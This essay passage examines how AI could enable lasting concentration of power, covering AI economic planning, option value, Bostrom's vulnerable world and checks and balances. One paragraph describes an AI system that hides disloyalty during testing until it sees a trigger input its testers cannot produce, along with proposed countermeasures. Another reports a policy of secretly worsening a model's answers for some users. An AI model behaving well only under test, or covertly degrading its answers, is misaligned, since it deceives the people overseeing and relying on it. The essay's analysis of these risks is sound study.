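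AI might also remove some of the internal conflicts that made IBM slow to exploit the personal computer. AI workers that shared one goal would have no commissions or mainframe division to protect. But the leading company might still delay a new product that would take sales from its old one.

### Could AI run a planned economy?

Concentrated control may also be inefficient. In the 1920s, the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist planner could not allocate machines and factories efficiently, because without private owners there would be no market prices for them. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board with enough information could set the prices. In 1945, Friedrich Hayek objected that the board could never have that information, because much useful knowledge is held by particular people in particular places, changes quickly and is hard to put into words.

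In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask whether AI weakens Hayek's objection. They model a company with a head office and two local managers, such as a chain with two cafés. All three decide how much effort to put in before they bargain over the profits. Owning a café strengthens a manager's position because she can keep running it if the bargaining fails, so she has more reason to learn what local customers want.

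Suppose a little more effort by one manager adds 12 to the value she and the head office can produce with her café, and 3 to what she can produce with it by herself. If she owns her café, the model's bargaining rule gives her a sixth of the first amount and half of the second, or 3.5 in total. If the head office owns both cafés, she can produce nothing by herself, but coordinating the cafés may make her effort more valuable. If coordination multiplies the 12 by λ, she receives 2λ. (In either case she also gets the same share of what her effort adds to the whole company.) Central ownership therefore gives her more reason to work if λ is greater than 1.75.

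The general condition is λ > 1 + 3α, where α is the fraction of the value the manager can produce without the head office. In this example, α is 3/12. The head office always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is certain to be more efficient when the condition holds, and it can be more efficient even when the condition does not hold.

Hayek's objection changes the result in favor of local ownership. If only the second manager knows how to run the second café, the head office can't use that café when bargaining with the first manager alone. That part of the bargain then no longer includes the gain from coordination, so the first manager gets only 2 under central ownership, compared with 3.5 if she owns her café.

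AI could turn local managers' knowledge into something the head office can own. Hayek's shopkeeper might have known which customers were loyal to a particular product, but a retailer can now learn this from sales records. AI can also analyse far more information than a human manager. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They find early evidence largely consistent with this. However, American corporate assets were already becoming more concentrated decades before modern AI, so the trend alone does not show that AI is responsible.

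Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument weakens Hayek's objection more than Mises's. With better records, a planner can know how many lorries are idle, but not necessarily what their steel would be worth in other uses if nobody can bid for it. People might also hide what they know from a planner who used it against them. And if millions of firms and households had their own AI, they might change their plans too quickly for a central system to keep up. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some conditions would still favour decentralised decisions.

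Even if planning remains inefficient, the inefficiency may not disperse power. Unlike the Soviet Union, a world government would have no richer rival, so it could waste half its output without anybody overtaking it. AI planning would therefore matter most to a leader that still had competitors, since it might remove one of the competitors' best chances of catching up.

### Objections to permanent control

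An AI system might hide its disloyalty during testing. Finnveden and colleagues discuss a system that behaves well until it sees something its testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number, so testing alone would never reveal the problem. They suggest supervising the system more closely when such an unusual input appears and using tools to examine its internal calculations. They predict that a ruler willing to spend enough could probably develop AI whose calculations could be understood with such tools.

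Copies may also fail together, whereas the earlier calculation assumed that their errors were independent. If there is a 0.1% chance that every copy contains the same mistake, making more copies can't reduce the total risk below 0.1%. A ruler could reduce the risk of a shared flaw by using differently designed systems, but those systems would be more likely to pursue different goals.

Such disagreements could produce factions, especially if parts of the institution learned different things or were many light years apart. Finnveden and colleagues suggest having one central interpreter of the goal, or agreeing in advance on how to settle disputes. They recognise that a central interpreter would be a single point of failure, and think several interpreters could check each other. The institution would then again depend on those interpreters agreeing.

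Human rulers could also quarrel. But MacAskill suggests that they could solve the commitment problem by building AI to enforce a treaty, if each could verify how the other's military systems worked. Such a treaty might help rival countries avoid war, or help a small group of rulers stay united against everyone else.

Long forecasts are especially vulnerable to causes nobody has thought of. A failure with a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year would probably not appear during a century of observation, but would almost certainly happen within a million years. An institution could run thousands of simulated copies of itself to find flaws in its systems sooner, but it could not test events it had failed to imagine. This is a strong reason to doubt that any rule would be permanent, though it would be of little help to people who had to wait thousands of years for the failure.

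AI could also help challengers by giving them skilled hackers, planners and engineers. Finnveden and colleagues say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need, since one successful attack might do more damage in a highly centralised world. They reply that the institution would have far more AI systems than its opponents. This argument is reasonable once one side is dominant, but less persuasive before then, because rivals only months behind could use similar systems to stop the leader from becoming dominant.

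Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described lock-in as a weak point in his own argument that this is the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "Most important century": Lock-in* (2021), he suggested that advanced technology could end sources of change such as ageing and death, but that competition between societies might continue. A dominant world power would have to eliminate that competition to lock in its power.

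### A 23% estimate

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, November 2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives this century and that people solve the alignment problem. If there is, for example, a 40% chance that both conditions hold, the chance that they hold and fewer than 25 people end up in control is about 9%.

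Most of the risk involves a head of government. In the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or the leader of a democracy allies with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's government could stop it.

nonplus reached these figures by combining direct gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were also gut estimates, and gave wide ranges. The model may help keep the estimates consistent, but it can't make up for the lack of comparable cases.

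The 23% does not include a separate estimate of how long the group's control would last. It also combines rule by one dictator with rule by a council of 24, although a council might be easier to break up. Nobody could overrule a dictator whose machines obeyed him, whereas each of the 24 might command some of the machines and fear that the others planned to take them.

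## Preventing concentration or reversing it later

Governments and companies have to decide how much concentration to allow before anyone knows whether they could undo it. Preventing it may mean giving up faster medical research or a lead over a hostile state, but if they allow it and it goes badly, they may be unable to reverse it. In the 1970s, economists studying the development of wild land worked out how to value the ability to change course later.

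### What a second chance is worth

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) consider irreversible decisions, such as clearing an ancient forest. An owner who leaves the forest alone this year can still clear it next year, after learning more about what it is worth. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open *option value*.

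Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. Let *A* be the later benefit of preserving the land and *B* the later benefit of developing it, both uncertain today. An owner who waits can learn *A* and *B* and pick the larger, so the expected benefit is E[max(*A*, *B*)]. An owner who must choose today can expect only the larger of the two averages, E[*A*] and E[*B*], which is never more and usually less. This holds even if the owner doesn't mind risk.

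Suppose a government is considering merging its country's leading AI developers into one project. There is a 60% chance that the merger produces a gain of 10, and a 40% chance that the project's leaders abuse their position and cause a loss of 10. Merging now has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Waiting a year causes a loss of 1 but reveals which case holds, so the government would merge them only in the good case. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 6 − 1 = 5. If the government waited and learned nothing, the expected value would be 2 − 1 = 1, so the information is worth 4.

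Now suppose the government could undo a bad merger with probability *r*. Merging now is then worth 2 + 4*r*, and waiting is still better unless *r* is more than 0.75. A government that is 70% sure it could break up the project later should still wait.

That threshold assumes that a merger does no harm before the government undoes it. If half the damage happens first, merging now is worth 2 + 2*r*, which is at most 4, so waiting is better even if reversal is certain.

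Waiting is also less useful if it might not settle the question. If the government has only a probability *q* of learning the answer during a year's delay, waiting is better when *q*(1 − *r*) is more than 0.25. With *q* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.6, the product is 0.2 and the government should go ahead. In a race, a year's delay might reduce the value of the outcome by 5 instead of 1, because a rival state could take the lead. Waiting would then be worth only 1, even if the government were certain to learn the answer.

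The people who decide may not bear the full loss. A company that would receive the whole gain but suffer only a fifth of the loss would value merging now at 6 − 0.8 = 5.2 and waiting at 5, so it would merge, although everyone together would be better off if it waited.

Option value may also matter less than the basic estimates of gain and loss. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about the forests' value. Similarly, in the example above, somebody who puts the chance of abuse at 5% instead of 40% should merge now, even if *r* is zero.

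### When nobody can undo dispersal

Irreversibility can also be a reason to act early. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, considers a policy that cuts pollution. Nobody can recover the money spent on cleaner equipment, which is a reason to wait, but the pollution that accumulates in the meantime is hard to remove, which is a reason to start now. In his example, where the policy costs $2 billion, waiting ten years is better by about $90 million if 2% of the pollutant disappears each year, but acting immediately is better by about $160 million if only 1% disappears.

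Dispersing power can also be irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, it cannot recall them, even if the model later turns out to help people make biological weapons, because anyone may have kept a copy. Nor can anyone erase knowledge of a dangerous technique once it has spread. The option-value argument against a hasty merger therefore also applies to a hasty release.

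*Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility* (Viscusi, 1985) found that decision-makers should start smaller when they might be unable to scale a policy down later, and larger when they might be unable to scale it up. If both are possible, either could be best. This suggests releasing a dangerous capability in stages, but there is no general answer when withholding it would leave power concentrated, perhaps permanently.

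Developers can also disperse AI in ways they can reverse, such as by renting out access to a model or lending computing time to researchers. But if a developer can withdraw access whenever it likes, users gain a useful service but very little power. A law could let the developer withdraw access only for stated reasons, such as a proven danger. That would protect users as long as a court could make the developer obey.

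### The vulnerable world

The strongest argument for central control is that some inventions might be too dangerous for a world of independent people and states. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. No government could have kept this secret for long or removed all the materials. Atomic bombs turned out to need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but Bostrom thinks this was luck.

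He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes that almost everybody condemns, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. People also have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. (By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.)

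Deterrence would not be enough. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. If the police stopped 99% of them, about 80 would still succeed.

Bostrom therefore considers what it would take to stop nearly all of them. In one scenario, everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious activity, and officers investigate. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. An effective world authority would also be necessary, because a pandemic that killed billions could start in a single country that refused to monitor its laboratories. The authority could be an international institution or, in principle, one dominant superpower.

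A government could not build such a system in the days between discovering a danger and suffering its effects. Bostrom suggests that it could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. This is again an argument about keeping options open, but whoever controlled the system later would decide whether to use it.

Bostrom acknowledges that danger and calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warned in 2013 that an established surveillance network "would be difficult to dismantle". A captured world government might also never allow experiments that could show people a better alternative.

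American surveillance law gives some support to both sides. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress gave the FBI broader powers to demand business records and set those powers to expire at the end of 2005. It kept renewing them until they lapsed in March 2020. The emergency powers lasted more than 18 years, but a working legislature could still let them end.

Bostrom replies that a system could require several independent parties to approve its use and show each official only what they need. He adds that building a careful system in calm times might keep frightened politicians from building a worse one in a crisis. Both replies are reasonable, but the safeguards would also have to survive that crisis.

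Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, or that stronger control would be desirable once all its dangers are counted. His argument supports only the power to stop extreme harms. It does not justify one company owning all the best AI models, for example, if several carefully supervised companies could prevent misuse equally well.

The argument probably applies to some AI dangers more than others. Defenders can use the same model as attackers to find and fix software flaws, but they cannot repair human bodies as quickly. For biology, Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of selling DNA-making machines to everyone. That would concentrate one service without centralizing control of the whole economy.

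### Acting before power is concentrated

The people who could prevent a concentration would need different kinds of leverage, and could lose it at different times.

| Early measure | Who must act | What they need | When they would lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared access to computing | Governments and cloud companies | Public money, or a law that cloud companies must obey | When a leader has bought most new chips and needs no outside customers |
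| Public research commons | Governments, universities and donors | Chips and skilled researchers | When the best methods and researchers are all inside private companies |
| Outside evaluators | Developers, or lawmakers if they refuse | Access to unreleased models, and a government willing to act on the findings | When the government depends too much on the company to punish it |
| Limits on military and police AI | Legislatures, courts and AI suppliers | Control of budgets and contracts | When machines loyal to one person can replace soldiers and police |
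| Mutual deterrence | Rival states | The ability to find and disable each other's projects | When a leader can hide or defend its project |

*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* proposes a research commons in which universities, companies and governments pool money, computing and staff, so that scientists can work on the most advanced AI without joining a private laboratory. The essay criticises a policy that allowed Anthropic to secretly worsen its model's answers for users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after complaints, but it could have chosen to keep it.

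The essay accepts that a commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. It might not need to, since DeepSeek roughly matched GPT-5 after eight and a half months with perhaps a seventh of the training compute. But a commons that published everything could not take back what it had released, and if it restricted its work, somebody would have to decide who got access.

Outside evaluators have no direct power over a developer. They help mainly by making waiting more informative, which raises *q* in the earlier example. An evaluator who can see that a company's unreleased model is far ahead of its rivals' models gives the government more time to respond.

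Limits on military AI are unusually urgent because enforcing them still depends partly on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. Forethought recommends that developers write rules against helping with coups into their models' instructions and their government contracts. Under these rules, AI systems would have to follow the law, and those that do AI research would have to refuse to give other models secret loyalties. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* adds that extreme military actions should require several independent authorisations. A president could cancel such rules later, but might have to do so while human officers could still object.

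*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence between states. If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals could sabotage the project, starting with hacking and going as far as attacks on data centres. This threat would make it unsafe for any state to try. Large data centres are easier to find than the Soviet uranium mines that American analysts missed in the 1940s, but a sudden improvement in the software running in one would be much harder to detect. A state that misjudged its rival's progress could start an unnecessary war. Deterrence between states also does not protect citizens whose own government has used AI to take control.

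### Acting afterwards

Late measures have the advantage that people can see what went wrong. Their disadvantage is that the company or ruler is by then stronger.

| Late measure | Who must act | What they need | When they would lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-up | Courts and competition authorities | A government that the company has to obey | When the company outgrows or captures the government |
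| Compulsory licensing | Courts or legislatures | The company's models, and rivals with enough computing to run them | When the company also controls the computing |
| Public ownership | National governments | Control of the data centres and cooperation from staff | When the company can switch its systems off or run them elsewhere |
| Expiring powers | Legislatures, which set the date in advance | Courts and armed forces that will enforce the date | When the holder commands those forces alone |

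Suppose again that a concentration has a 40% chance of turning out badly and costing 10. An early measure costs 1 and works 80% of the time, so the expected total cost is 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8. A late measure, which also costs 1 but is used only if the concentration turns out badly, has the same expected total cost if it works 65% of the time. Acting late can therefore be the better plan even if it is somewhat less reliable, because it avoids the cost of the measure in the 60% of cases where the concentration does no harm. If the late measure works only 20% of the time, the expected total cost of acting late is 3.6, twice that of acting early.

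The American antitrust case over Google's search business took five years to reach a remedy, so courts may be a reasonable choice against a company whose advantage grows slowly. If a company's power could double every few months, the chance of success might fall below 65% before the trial started.

Rose Hadshar's *New 80k problem profile* leaves open whether it is better to stop power grabs early, when they look more like a gradual erosion of checks and balances, or late, when people can recognise them. Opponents have more leverage early on but may struggle to persuade anybody that there is a problem.

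Compulsory licensing would disperse power only if others could run the models. Similarly, free patents did little for manufacturers who still had to sell to Bell. Public ownership would take power from a company's owners but could concentrate even more of it in the government. The government could reduce this danger by giving separate bodies control of the data centres, the models and the military's access to them, but it would have to do so before one body controlled the others.

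Powers that expire automatically have a practical advantage over other late measures, because their supporters must win a vote to keep them, rather than their opponents having to win one to end them. A divided legislature is enough to let them lapse. But an expiry date is a promise, so it runs into the commitment problem. Rome's dictators traditionally held office for no more than six months, but Sulla became dictator without a time limit in 82 BC after his army won a civil war, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC after winning another. Some of Caesar's opponents, who then had no legal end date to wait for, killed him.

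### Several powers that can refuse

A middle position between central control and complete decentralisation is that a few strong institutions should check one another. Dean Ball, who leads an OpenAI team that studies how AI might change free societies, defended this position in the first post on the team's blog, where he gave his own opinions. He argues that America's founders wanted to set ambitious people and institutions against each other so that none could dominate, rather than to decentralise power as much as possible.

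Ball thinks the balance would be wrong if any malicious person could easily harm thousands of others, but also if one company or a small group of companies determined how the economy worked. He would reserve collective control for a small class of serious risks, keep that control as narrow as possible, and otherwise favour individuals and small organisations. He wants investigators to be able to trace any AI action that could injure people or damage their property to a responsible person or organisation. He also wants people to be able to use AI anonymously in many settings, and admits that his principles conflict to some extent.

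In an essay excerpted in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, Alex Chalmers of the Cosmos Institute suggests that professional bodies, universities and open-source communities could do some of the checking by governing the use of AI in the fields they understand. Doctors could set rules for medical AI, for instance. States would handle a few larger problems, such as protecting the most powerful models from theft.

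Whether more independent actors make the world safer depends on what each can do alone. Suppose ten organisations each have a 1% chance a year of releasing a catastrophic capability. The chance that at least one does is almost 10% a year. But suppose an AI-run army needs three officials to approve an attack on civilians, and each has a 10% chance of approving an unlawful one. If they decide independently, the chance that all three approve is 0.1%, though their approvals are hardly independent if one president appoints and can dismiss all three. Dividing power is therefore most useful when it lets more people stop a dangerous action without letting more people start one.

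People who want more decentralisation can object that this view leaves the largest companies in place. Chalmers says that groups such as the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute want to move authority to the communities that AI affects most. He replies that these groups have no good account of when to trust experts or how to prevent a small group from capturing the new institutions. But he concedes that checks by AI users cannot end the concentration among the companies that build the best models. A medical association's threat to forbid its members to use a model is not credible if hospitals cannot work without that model. Ball also works for one of the companies whose power his proposals would have to limit.

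Supporters of central control object that several powers may fail to cooperate when it matters most. Bostrom points out that the superpowers made only limited progress on nuclear disarmament in decades of trying, although both knew an accident could destroy them. Companies and states that check one another also have a reason to race. A balance of power would need at least some enforceable common limits, perhaps on a few biological capabilities and on autonomous weapons, and the parties would have to agree on them even though any of them could refuse.
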